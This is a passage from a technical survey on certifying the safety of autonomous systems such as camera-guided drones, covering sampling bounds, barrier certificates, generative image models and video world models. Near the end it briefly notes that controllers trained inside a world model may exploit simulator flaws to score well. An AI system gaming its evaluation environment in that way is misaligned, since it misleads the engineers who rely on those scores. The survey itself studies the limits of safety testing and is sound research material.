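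The formula suggests that the method would perform poorly, because the last term remains even if no run fails and the first two terms vanish. With α = 0.5, a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence requires about 17 million runs, compared with 3 million runs without a failure for plain sampling. A sharper inequality would require fewer runs, but probably not many fewer. If an engineer knows nothing about where failures lie, failures with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ could be anywhere in the space of scenarios, and it takes on the order of a million ordinary runs to have a good chance of hitting them. The large speed-ups in the literature therefore depend on knowing, or assuming, where the failures are. This assumption is quite reasonable for highway traffic, since most crashes need another vehicle nearby, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network that reads camera images.

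Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, even if the engineer stops the levels early. This protects against false alarms, but a safety certificate needs protection against an estimate that is too low.

### The limits of testing

The strictest standards require an impractical number of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could never establish such reliability for software. They also rejected the usual alternative of running several independently written programs and voting on their outputs. The reliability calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and demonstrating that would take just as much testing.

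Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers built the system.

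Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. US road crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. O'Kelly and colleagues quote them as saying that clear proof of safety could take "hundreds of billions of miles" in some scenarios. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) cites a Bloomberg estimate from the previous October that Waymo's cars, which had covered 20 million miles in a decade, would need to drive another 25 times that distance to show, even roughly, that they killed fewer people than bus drivers do.

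Simulation weakens the part of this argument about time. O'Kelly and colleagues ran their highway simulation at up to 30 times real speed on each processor. At that rate, 10,000 processors would simulate 3 billion hours in about 14 months, which a large company could afford. But the simulator would have to reproduce, at the right frequency, hazards that occur once in a billion hours, and hardly anyone has data on those. Even the frequency of ordinary crashes is difficult to reproduce. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that traffic models built from recorded driving may get it wrong because the recordings contain so few crashes. To correct this, the paper adjusts the probabilities of various human errors until the simulated crash types match accident statistics, assuming that each error causes crashes in proportion to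 how often people make it.

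## Can a bound for the whole horizon be proved from a model of each step?

The binomial bound treats each landing as a single draw and ignores the steps within it. Engineers usually know how thrust moves the drone, how hard a given wind pushes it, and what the controller does at a given position. If they can state the probabilities of what happens in the next twentieth of a second, for every situation the drone can be in, they can calculate the failure probability over all 1,000 steps without simulating any landings. The calculation also gives a separate result for each starting position, whereas a count of failures gives an average over starting positions.

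### The recursion, worked by hand

Suppose that the drone is always in one of three states: near the centre line, near the edge of the corridor, or outside it. At each step it moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | To centre | To edge | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Outside | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row keeps a drone that has left the corridor outside for good, because the landing has already failed. Let V_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. With no steps left, V_0 is 1 outside and 0 elsewhere. For every further step,

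V_k(s) = Σ_{s'} P(s, s') V_{k−1}(s')

where P(s, s') is the entry in the table. With one step left, a drone at the edge fails with probability 0.001 and a centred drone cannot fail. With two steps left, a centred drone must first drift to the edge and then leave, which has probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. From the edge the figure is 0.099 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.001099. With three steps left, the centred drone's figure is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001099, or about 0.000021. After 1,000 rounds of this arithmetic, the failure probability is 0.0109 from the centre and 0.0120 from the edge.

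*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the recursion as the same linear operation repeated at every step. After the first few steps, the probability of still being safe shrinks by nearly the same factor at each step, whatever the starting state. In the three-state example, the factor is 0.999989. The starting state only scales this probability, and starting at the edge lowers it by as much as 100 extra steps would. The drone fails with probability 0.67 over 100,000 steps, and it is certain to fail over an unlimited time. Even an exact certificate therefore weakens as the horizon grows, because the drone has more chances to fail.

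### What the state has to include

The recursion works only if the probabilities for the next step depend on the current state and on nothing earlier. This is the *Markov property*, and camera errors can easily violate it. Suppose the earlier network, which misreads one image in 500, pushes the drone out of its corridor when it misreads 20 in a row. An engineer who models the errors as independent gets a chance of (1/500)²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁴, for any given stretch of 20 images. But if all the errors come from landings in low sun, where the network misreads every image, then one landing in 500 fails, and a certificate that assumes independence would be worthless even though its arithmetic is correct.

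The solution is to include the sun's position in the state, so that a drone in low sun has its own row in the table. Wind must also be included, because a two-second gust lasts for 40 steps. Samari and colleagues observe that existing data-driven methods for random systems typically handle only noise that is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. Each quantity an engineer adds to the state to meet this condition makes the calculation larger.

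### From infinitely many states to boxes

The boxes of states that Bacci and Parker used in 2020 keep the table finite when positions and speeds vary continuously. For a neural controller that picks from a fixed list of commands, their method has four steps:

1. Take a box, such as all states in which the drone is 0.4 to 0.5 metres right of the centre line and drifting outwards at up to 0.1 metres per second.
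2. Split the box into pieces, so that the network gives the same command everywhere within a piece. A search algorithm finds the pieces by analysing the network over whole regions at once.
3. For each piece, compute a new box that contains every state the drone could reach in one step. Do this for the case in which the command works and for each possible fault, such as a command that the motors ignore or carry out twice.
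4. Run the recursion over the boxes, using the piece with the highest failure probability each time.

Every real state lies in some piece, and every real successor lies in one of the computed boxes. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is therefore never lower than the true failure probability of any state in the starting box. It can be much higher, because a computed box is usually larger than the set of states the drone can reach, and the next step starts from this enlarged box. After many steps, the boxes may extend outside the corridor even if the drone would never leave it in a real landing.

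Smaller boxes reduce the excess, but their number grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 20 intervals for each quantity, a drone described by its position and velocity in three dimensions needs 64 million boxes. Adding its orientation and rotation rates brings the total to 4 × 10¹⁵.

### Step probabilities estimated from data

Engineers seldom know the step probabilities exactly, but they can estimate them from recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, a command and the state one step later. The recursion uses each estimate up to 1,000 times, so a small uncertainty grows into a large one.

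Suppose that the zero in the top row of the table comes from 30,000 recorded steps that began near the centre, none of which ended outside the corridor. At 95% confidence, the binomial upper bound on the probability that a centred drone leaves the corridor in one step is 0.0001. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 raises the failure probability over 1,000 steps from 0.011 to 0.10, even if all the other entries are exact. The 30,000 steps make up 30 landings, and counting 30 whole landings without a failure gives a bound of 0.095, so splitting the landings into steps has not produced a tighter bound.

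Physics does help, because at landing speeds a drone near the centre line can't cross the edge of the corridor within a twentieth of a second. The engineer can therefore set the probability of that crossing to zero without any data, which brings the bound back down to 0.011. A model of each step gives a better bound than counting when it contains knowledge like this.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies the recursion to logs of AI agents that use software tools. It collects all the transition tables consistent with the logs and computes the bound for the worst of them. An agent's earlier results influence which situations it meets later and how often, so the number of visits to a situation is correlated with the outcomes of those visits, and a confidence bound for a fixed sample size does not apply.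 The method therefore fixes a number of visits per situation before seeing any data, uses exactly that many, and discards the rest. If a situation has too few visits, the method treats its outcome as completely unknown, so a shortage of data can loosen the certificate but cannot make it invalid. The method also assumes some prior knowledge of the structure of the transitions, which is consistent with the results in the drone table.

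For physical systems, the tool *DARSY* (2026) builds a finite model from sampled transitions, without needing the equations of motion or measurements of the noise. It then computes a controller and a lower bound on the probability that the controller completes its task. The bound is wrong for at most a chosen fraction of datasets.

The amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of quantities in the state, called its dimension. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, prove that the error in their estimated transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d the dimension. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions, 512 times in six, and 32,768 times in twelve. The result is asymptotic, so it describes the trend as data accumulate but doesn't give a margin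 of error for the dataset at hand.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids the table altogether. It consists of a single function B of the state that satisfies four conditions:

- B(x) ≤ γ at every permitted starting state
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- E[ B(x_{t+1}) | x_t = x ] ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state

Under the last condition, B grows by at most c per step on average. If c is zero, B is a *supermartingale* along the run, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one.

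The bound follows in a few lines. Stop the clock when the drone leaves the corridor, or at step T if it never does, and write B_end for the value of B at that moment. B starts at γ or less and gains at most c on average in each of at most T steps, so the expected value of B_end is at most γ + cT. B_end is at least 1 in every failed landing and at least 0 in every other landing, so its expected value is also at least the failure probability. Hence

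P(failure within T steps) ≤ E[B_end] ≤ γ + cT

*Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* (Schön, Zhong and Soudjani, 2026) traces this result to Kushner's 1967 work. The bound can be very tight. In the three-state example, if B is 0 at the centre, 0.0011 at the edge and 1 outside, then B grows on average by 0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011 from the centre and by slightly less from the edge. With γ = 0 and c = 0.000011, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.011, and the true value is 0.0109.

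For a continuous system, engineers have to search for B within some family of functions, and the best function in that family may be much worse. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound for a landing is 0.01 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the growth term. After 9,900 steps, or about ten landings, the bound reaches 1 and is useless. To certify a failure probability of 0.001 per landing, the engineer would need a B that grows by less than 0.000001 per step.

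Even with a correct model, the formula is loose over long horizons, partly because it adds c, the largest expected growth anywhere in the corridor, at every step, including steps at which B falls on average. Jang and colleagues describe bounds of this family as often overly conservative. Schön and colleagues note that even an arbitrarily complex barrier with unlimited data may give a bound below the true safety probability, while the bounds from box methods approach it as the boxes shrink. Letting B depend on the number of steps left would remove this looseness in principle, because the exact failure probability V_k then satisfies all the conditions with c = 0, but finding V_k means solving the original recursion.

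### Training a barrier and checking it

Engineers can use a neural network for B, because networks can represent complicated functions. They draw sample states and train the network with a penalty for every broken condition: a value above γ at a starting state, a value below 1 at an unsafe state, or too much expected growth at a safe state. They measure the growth by averaging B over many possible next states.

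After training, B may satisfy the conditions at every sample but violate them between samples, which would invalidate the proof. A second program therefore checks the whole state space. It divides the space into boxes and, for each box, works through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper limits on each neuron's value. If these limits show the conditions hold throughout the box, the box passes. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again. If it finds a state that actually violates a condition, the engineer adds that state to the training samples and retrains B.

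The training doesn't have to be reliable, because any network that passes the check is a valid barrier. But the check needs a model of the drone's motion and of the noise, as well as the controller's network. Like the abstraction method, it also splits the same high-dimensional space into boxes.

### Barriers from sampled transitions

When nobody knows the equations of motion, engineers have to estimate the growth of B from data. Schön and colleagues use a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two states are. They estimate the expected next value of B at a state x as a weighted sum over the N recorded transitions:

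E[ B(next state) | x ] ≈ Σ_{i=1..N} w_i(x) B(x_i⁺)

Here x_i⁺ is the state that followed the i-th recorded state, and the weight w_i(x) is larger when the i-th recorded state is more similar to x. B is built from a limited number of sine and cosine waves, so it cannot change abruptly between neighbouring points, and its values on a fine enough grid limit its values everywhere else. The search for B then becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, which minimises γ + cT.

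To allow for error in the estimated model, the method requires the growth condition to hold for every model within a radius ε of it. In effect, B must satisfy the condition with a margin proportional to ε at every step. If the true system lies within the radius with 95% confidence, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, turned the method into a tool, which they describe as the first to give numerical safety guarantees for random systems known only through data. They tested it with these results:

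| System | Steps | Certified safety probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional linear system | 15 | 93% | 1 second |
| Two-dimensional nonlinear system, Barr2 | 5 | 63% | 5 minutes |
| Two-dimensional nonlinear system, Barr3 | 5 | 52% | 3 minutes |
| Car overtaking under a neural controller | 5 | 54% | 94 minutes |

Simulations from selected starting points gave estimates of about 95% to 100% for the true safety probabilities. The certified values are much lower, and for the nonlinear systems they cover only five steps. In the more detailed Barr3 experiment of Schön and colleagues, a richer barrier had γ = 0.263 and c = 0.047, which certifies a safety probability of at least 50% over five steps. With the same barrier, the bound would guarantee nothing over 16 steps.

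The car's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and its controller is a network with two layers of 200 neurons. Schön and colleagues certified the 54% safety probability in the table by treating the estimated model as exact. When they raised ε to 0.021, the certified probability fell to 5%. They report that the theoretical formulas for ε tend to be too cautious in practice, so users often pick the radius by hand or calibrate it on data. A hand-picked radius has no definite confidence level, so the certificate lacks one of its two probabilities.

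The experiments on the nonlinear systems used only 1,000 transitions each, but the transitions have to be independent and start from states spread evenly over the whole space, including states near a crash. Collecting them is easy in a simulator but dangerous with a real aircraft. The size of the grid is a larger obstacle. The car needed 70 points in each of three dimensions, or 343,000 in total, and the same spacing in six dimensions would need about 10¹¹. If the equations of motion are known, a separate solver can formally check the finished barrier, as *LUCID* does for the linear system.

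### One step, or forever

A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high confidence, up to a small error. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers generally cannot get a guarantee over many steps from data alone. Methods that offer one typically also need other knowledge, such as a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring states. They also question the proofs of several earlier methods, which take an inequality that applies to a fixed function and use it for a barrier chosen with the same data. Testing many controllers and trusting the best score, which may be partly due to luck, is the same kind of error.

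Wu and colleagues give a guarantee for only a single step. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe region have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying in the region at the next step. Their simplest version uses one observed transition per state. Another uses several transitions from the same state, which requires a simulator or some way to reset the system. A third lets the guaranteed probability vary from state to state. According to a sampling formula they cite, the simplest version would need about 128 million transitions for a barrier with 50 adjustable coefficients, δ = 10⁻⁶ and α₁ = α₂ = 0.001.

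They propose reapplying the guarantee at each step while the system runs, and they acknowledge that this does not make every run safe, but the problem seems more serious than that. The share α₁ is measured over the volume of the safe region, whereas a controlled drone spends nearly all its time in a thin column above the pad. If the bad 0.1% of states lie in that column, every landing may pass through them. Even if no state were bad, α₂ = 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps would add up to 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing about the whole landing.

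Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) certify safety for all future time in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, though their probabilities are unknown. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a *robust invariant set*, a set of states that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. The three-state drone has no such set because it can always drift to the edge and then leave the safe region. If the 0.001 in its table were 0, the centre and the edge together would form one.

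The method first uses the equations and the assumed limits on the disturbance to compute an invariant set, which the system cannot leave once it enters. It then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches this set safely within a finite number of steps. Once the system is in the set, the length of the horizon no longer matters. This guarantee holds only while the disturbance stays within the assumed limits. If the limit is a wind speed of 8 metres per second and a gust of 9 arrives in the third year, the proof no longer applies, and a finite record of wind cannot rule out such a gust. The published implementation also covers only systems described by polynomials, which excludes most neural controllers.

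### Predicting the outcome of the whole run

*Safety Certification is Classification* (2026) argues that computing the bound recursively, one step at a time, compounds error until the bound is uninformative. It therefore estimates the T-step probability directly from whole runs. For the drone, an engineer would simulate many landings from different starting states, label each as failed or successful, and train a classifier to predict the label from the starting state. The classifier's output is an estimate of the failure probability over all 1,000 steps.

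This keeps small errors from multiplying, because no estimate feeds into another. It also removes the need for the Markov property, because the label already reflects the effect of a gust that lasts two seconds or sun that blinds the camera throughout.

The classifier has several disadvantages compared with the recursion. Thirty landings provide only 30 labels, whereas the recursion could learn from their 30,000 transitions. A longer horizon requires new, longer runs. Failures may also be too rare to learn from, since at a failure probability of 0.001, 10,000 landings contain only about ten. The classifier also doesn't provide a bound by itself. To get one, the engineer could use it to select starting states that look safe, simulate new landings from those states, and apply the binomial bound to the results. The certificate would then hold on average over the selected states. Extending it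 to each of them would again require an assumption about how quickly risk can change from one state to the next.

### What a bound for every starting state is worth

The average failure probability can be low even if the drone always fails from some starting states. Suppose it fails whenever it begins its descent from one small region, and one landing in 2,000 begins there. Its average failure probability is 0.0005, so it has a fair chance of passing a test with a limit of 0.001. But a customer whose rooftop forces the drone to approach through that region would lose it on the first day. A barrier certificate with a bound of 0.001 rules this out, because the bound holds for every permitted starting state. The certificate also remains valid if customers begin their landings from different places than the developer expected, but not if they fly in different wind.

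In the Barr3 experiment, the barrier gives a looser bound on the failure probability than complete runs would with the same amount of data. The experiment's 1,000 transitions are equivalent to 200 runs of five steps. Simulation from one starting state gave a safety probability of 85% to 88%, so 200 runs from there would contain about 27 failures, and the binomial bound on the failure probability would be about 0.18. The barrier's bound is 0.50. Some of the difference may reflect a higher risk of failure, since the barrier also covers starting states closer to danger than the one simulated, but much of it probably comes from the method.

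The binomial bound does not depend on how many quantities the state contains, but proofs from a step model get harder as that number grows. A drone that lands by camera is a hard case because its state would have to include everything that determines the next picture, such as the angle of the sun, the texture of the roof and the puddles on it. An engineer can shrink the state by treating camera errors as random noise in the estimated position, but then has to show that the errors do not persist from one image to the next.

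## How are camera images and other inputs generated for a certificate?

To compute where a drone can go over 1,000 steps, an engineer must know which command the controller gives in each state. A controller that lands the drone by camera takes images as input rather than positions, so the engineer first needs a model of which image each state produces, and no equation provides one for a real rooftop. Dividing the set of all possible images into boxes instead is infeasible, even for tiny images. With only two intervals per pixel, an 8-by-16 greyscale image gives about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes, and almost all of them contain only visual noise that no camera would record.

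The usual solution is to train a *generator*, a network that draws the picture for a given state.

### Joining a generator to the controller

The construction has five steps:

1. Record many pairs, each consisting of a state and the image that the camera took there.
2. Train a network g that takes a state s and usually a few extra numbers z, called *latent variables*, and returns an image. The latent variables stand for whatever changes the picture while the drone stays in the same state, such as the light.
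3. Feed the generator's images into the controller C. The combined network C(g(s, z)) turns a handful of numbers into a command, so methods for controllers without cameras can analyse it.
4. For each box of states, compute limits on the commands that the combined network can give, over every state in the box and every permitted z.
5. Use these limits and the equations of motion f to compute a box that contains every possible next state, and repeat until the end of the horizon.

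If no box extends outside the corridor, the drone cannot leave it in the *surrogate loop*, in which the generator replaces the camera:

s_{t+1} = f( s_t, C(g(s_t, z_t)) )

This guarantee is deterministic and does not assume that camera errors are independent. At each step, z_t can take any permitted value, including the same bad value every time. The guarantee therefore covers a landing with the sun in the lens throughout, provided that some permitted z makes the generator produce an image with the sun in the lens.

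Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the construction to a Cessna that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. Their generator was a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Its inputs were the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones and replaced the GAN with a smaller network that approximates it, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes. They then divided the states into 16,384 boxes and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. From headings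 within 10 degrees of the correct one, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

Both results apply only to images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest of those images. The distances revealed a problem with a second generator, which seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would not have covered most views that include a dash. The better generator was also flawed, producing odd images when its latent variables were near the ends of their range. Katz and colleagues therefore narrowed that range from ±1 to ±0.8, which barely affected the distances. All their images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

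### How much variation should the generator have?

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to real conditions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that verifiers therefore have to consider many images the camera would never produce. They removed the latent variables, and the resulting *deterministic world model* generates a single image for each state.

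Their training method gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the controller, which they find by covering small patches of each training image and measuring how much the command changes. A second penalty applies when the controller responds differently to the generated image and the original. In a benchmark where a car has to reach a hilltop, this penalty reduced the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018. When they made the penalty very strong, the images became several times less accurate but the car's path stayed accurate, because the generator had learned to reproduce the controller's responses rather than the camera's images. An engineer who retrains the controller would therefore have to check the generator again, and probably retrain it.

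Geng and colleagues compared their model with a GAN on four systems over 20 steps. They measured how far the surrogate loop drifted from the original loop, as a share of the range of possible states. They also measured the width of the verifier's interval for the robustness score, because the verifier can't determine whether a system meets its specification when that interval includes both positive and negative scores.

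| System | Drift, GAN | Drift, deterministic model | Score interval, GAN | Score interval, deterministic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 5.49% | 0.80% | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Car on a hill | 3.52% | 0.07% | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car | 5.26% | 4.45% | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The intervals are between 1.9 and 69 times narrower with the deterministic model. After 800 seconds of computing, the verifier had still classified only 44% of the braking car's starting states as meeting or violating the specification, compared with 92% for the pole on a cart.

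Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the surrogate loop, not the real system, and they leave a statistical bound on the difference between the two to future work. The "real" camera images in their comparison come from simulators, so the drift in the table is between the surrogate loop and a simulated one.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a deterministic model leaves out the environmental variation that makes cameras hard to verify. The narrowing in the table probably comes partly from considering fewer images. Leaving out this variation hardly matters for a pole on a cart in a simple simulator, where the state more or less determines the image, but it matters for a rooftop, which looks different at noon and at dusk. Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables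 and give each a physical meaning, such as lighting, and a stated range. A certificate for the drone could then list the conditions it covers, which a certificate based on a GAN cannot do.

They tested this on a car that must brake before an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and a horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. In a greyscale version of the problem, with images generated by a GAN, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. Their procedure decided all 10,000 boxes of starting states, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. In the colour version, using their own image generator, they decided just over 80% of the boxes in 550 hours.

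The most accurate perception network tested was also harder to verify than a simpler one. It misjudged the distance to the obstacle by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler network. In about ten hours of computing, the procedure verified 10 boxes with the accurate network and 120 with the simpler one. A developer who needs a proof may therefore be tempted to install the less accurate network. Akinwande and colleagues also concede that nothing formally relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

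### Are real images close to generated ones?

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, make the missing link an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under conditions ω, such as the light and the weather. They assume a fixed distance ε such that

for every s and ω, some z satisfies ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

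The verifier then covers every image the generator can produce and every image within ε of one of them. If the assumption is true and the equations of motion are correct, the computed boxes contain every state the real system can reach.

The starting states are handled by sampling, which is why the method is only "semi-probabilistic". Ma and colleagues draw N starting states from the operating distribution and verify each one against all permitted images. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ,

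P( safe for the whole horizon ) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The paper uses 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, its formula cannot certify a safety probability above 97%, even if every state passes. The binomial bound would give 99.85% from the same result, so the formula is needlessly loose. The experiments covered a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a real model car in a miniature city. For the model car, the generator was adapted using 400 hand-labelled photographs. The paper reports no measured value of ε.

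The assumption covers every state and every condition, so no finite set of photographs can confirm it, although a single photograph too far from all the generated ones would refute it. An engineer can use data to support a weaker, statistical version. Suppose the engineer records 3,000 real landings, tracks the drone's true position from outside, and compares each picture with the closest generated one for that position. If every picture lies within ε, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of landings under the same conditions contain a picture that lies farther away. Adding this 0.1% to the 0.15% from the starting states gives a failure probability of at most 0.25%, with 90% confidence.

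Flying 3,000 real landings without a failure would certify the drone directly, and with a better bound. But checking the images allows a human pilot to fly the landings, and the recordings remain useful for later controllers that pass through the same states.

Choosing a larger ε makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the proof harder. Katz and colleagues point out that turning one pixel from white to black moves an image by a distance of 1. A puddle that turns ten white pixels black moves it by about 3.2. If ε is 3.2, the proof must also cover images in which any other ten pixels have changed, including those that mark the landing pad. Earlier work found sequences of small image disturbances that steered the taxiing aircraft off its runway, and a large ε would allow such disturbances too.

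The theorem may give no guarantee in conditions missing from the generator's training data, such as fog. A generator trained only on clear days has no z for fog, and the closest image it can generate may be many times ε away from the real one. The certified probability would then be the same whether the drone landed safely or hit a wall. Recording more clear days would not reveal the problem. The engineer can collect images in fog and add fog density as a latent variable, or restrict the certificate to clear weather and keep the drone on the ground otherwise.

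### Video models as test environments

The generators described so far draw small pictures of one type of scene. Video world models can produce detailed colour video of many scenes, but they are far too large for current verifiers. Akinwande and colleagues could not fit the verification problem for a generator with 3.86 million parameters into the memory of their processor. Engineers therefore use video models as simulators, mostly for robot arms and cars. (They can also use world models to forecast the next few seconds during operation, which is a different task.)

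A test in a video model starts from a real image. The controller chooses an action, the video model predicts the next images, and the controller responds to them. Unlike a physics simulator, a video model does not record the true distances between objects, so a person or another AI model usually watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. As with any simulator, the binomial bound applies only to the failure probability inside the video model.

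*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison with real robots described here. The team adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to a robot with two arms and four cameras. They tested eight versions of a controller on five tasks and ran more than 1,600 real trials. The adapted model's predictions ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For one version, the team also edited the scenes by adding toys, changing the background or replacing the object to pick up. Across these changes, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be an exact rising straight line.

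They also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both failures occurred again when they rebuilt the scenes with real props. This is a good use for a video model because engineers can check each failure it finds, though they can't check the ones it misses. The model made a new object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and its runs lasted only 8 seconds, whereas the drone takes 50 seconds to land.

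Other groups report similar or higher correlations with real robots:

- The video company Runway tested eight controllers in its own model and found a correlation of 0.95, as Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*. They say that they tested the ranking and not the absolute success rates.
- *ProWorld* (2026) also reports 0.95, for three controllers on four tasks.
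- *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, with 20 real trials per controller. With so few trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers. However, its model received the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the controllers never had to respond to a generated image. This tests the video predictions but not the closed loop.

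For driving, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a controller ranked the same in its world model as in real vehicles, for dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale rises with safety and the other with danger. Waymo (2026) has built a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data. A spokeswoman told TTNews that it lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", which means the fleet has no recordings of those situations to check the simulation against.

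The most worrying errors for a certificate are those that turn failures into successes. *ProWorld* gives the example of a gripper that misses an object, but the video shows the object being lifted. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model made this kind of error often enough that the fitted line predicts a success rate of about 9% for a controller that never succeeds. Additional training reduced the average error in the success rate, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The Veo model erred in the opposite direction, so engineers cannot assume that video models are always too optimistic or always too cautious.

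*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors in seven world models by comparing five controllers on each of 20 tasks, mainly using a conventional simulator as the reference. The best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference, and two models had negative correlations. Repeating the reference runs gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance explains little of the difference. The models also showed failures at the wrong stage of a task. In one task, 66% of reference runs failed while grasping a small block, compared with 6% of one world model's runs, in which most failures came later.

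Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene that caused a large drop in success. Turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced one controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the predictions understated the change in success rate. For the drone, a similar error might hide the wind speed or sun angle at which landings begin to fail.

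### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Many of these studies judge a world model by whether it ranks controllers correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, treats the correlation between simulated and real success rates as its central measure. A certificate requires the failure probability itself, and a model can get the ranking exactly right while getting every probability wrong. Suppose that four drone controllers have these failure rates:

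| Controller | Failures per 10,000 real landings | Failures per 10,000 generated landings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 6 |
| D | 80 | 8 |

The world model ranks the four controllers perfectly, and its failure rates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real ones. But if the limit is 10 failures per 10,000 landings, all four controllers meet it in the world model and none does in reality. Generating a million landings per controller would produce a convincing bound below the limit for each one, and every bound would be false. The world model can still help a developer decide which controller to improve or test first.

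*PiL-World* (2026) reports an absolute measure of error, the difference between the simulated and real success rates, along with how long each video runs before the first obvious hallucination. But the errors are still far too large to certify that failures are rare. The improved model in *DreamTrue* has an average error of 7.1 percentage points, 71 times a failure limit of 0.001. Real trials can help correct such an error once they have measured it.

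A good ranking of familiar controllers may not extend to new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Training a controller inside a world model makes such exploitation more likely, because the training rewards any behaviour that scores well there, even if it works only because of a flaw. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes training driving controllers this way and reports that road testers noticed improvements, but it gives no figures from the road tests.

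## How can predictions certify the next stretch of operation while the system runs?

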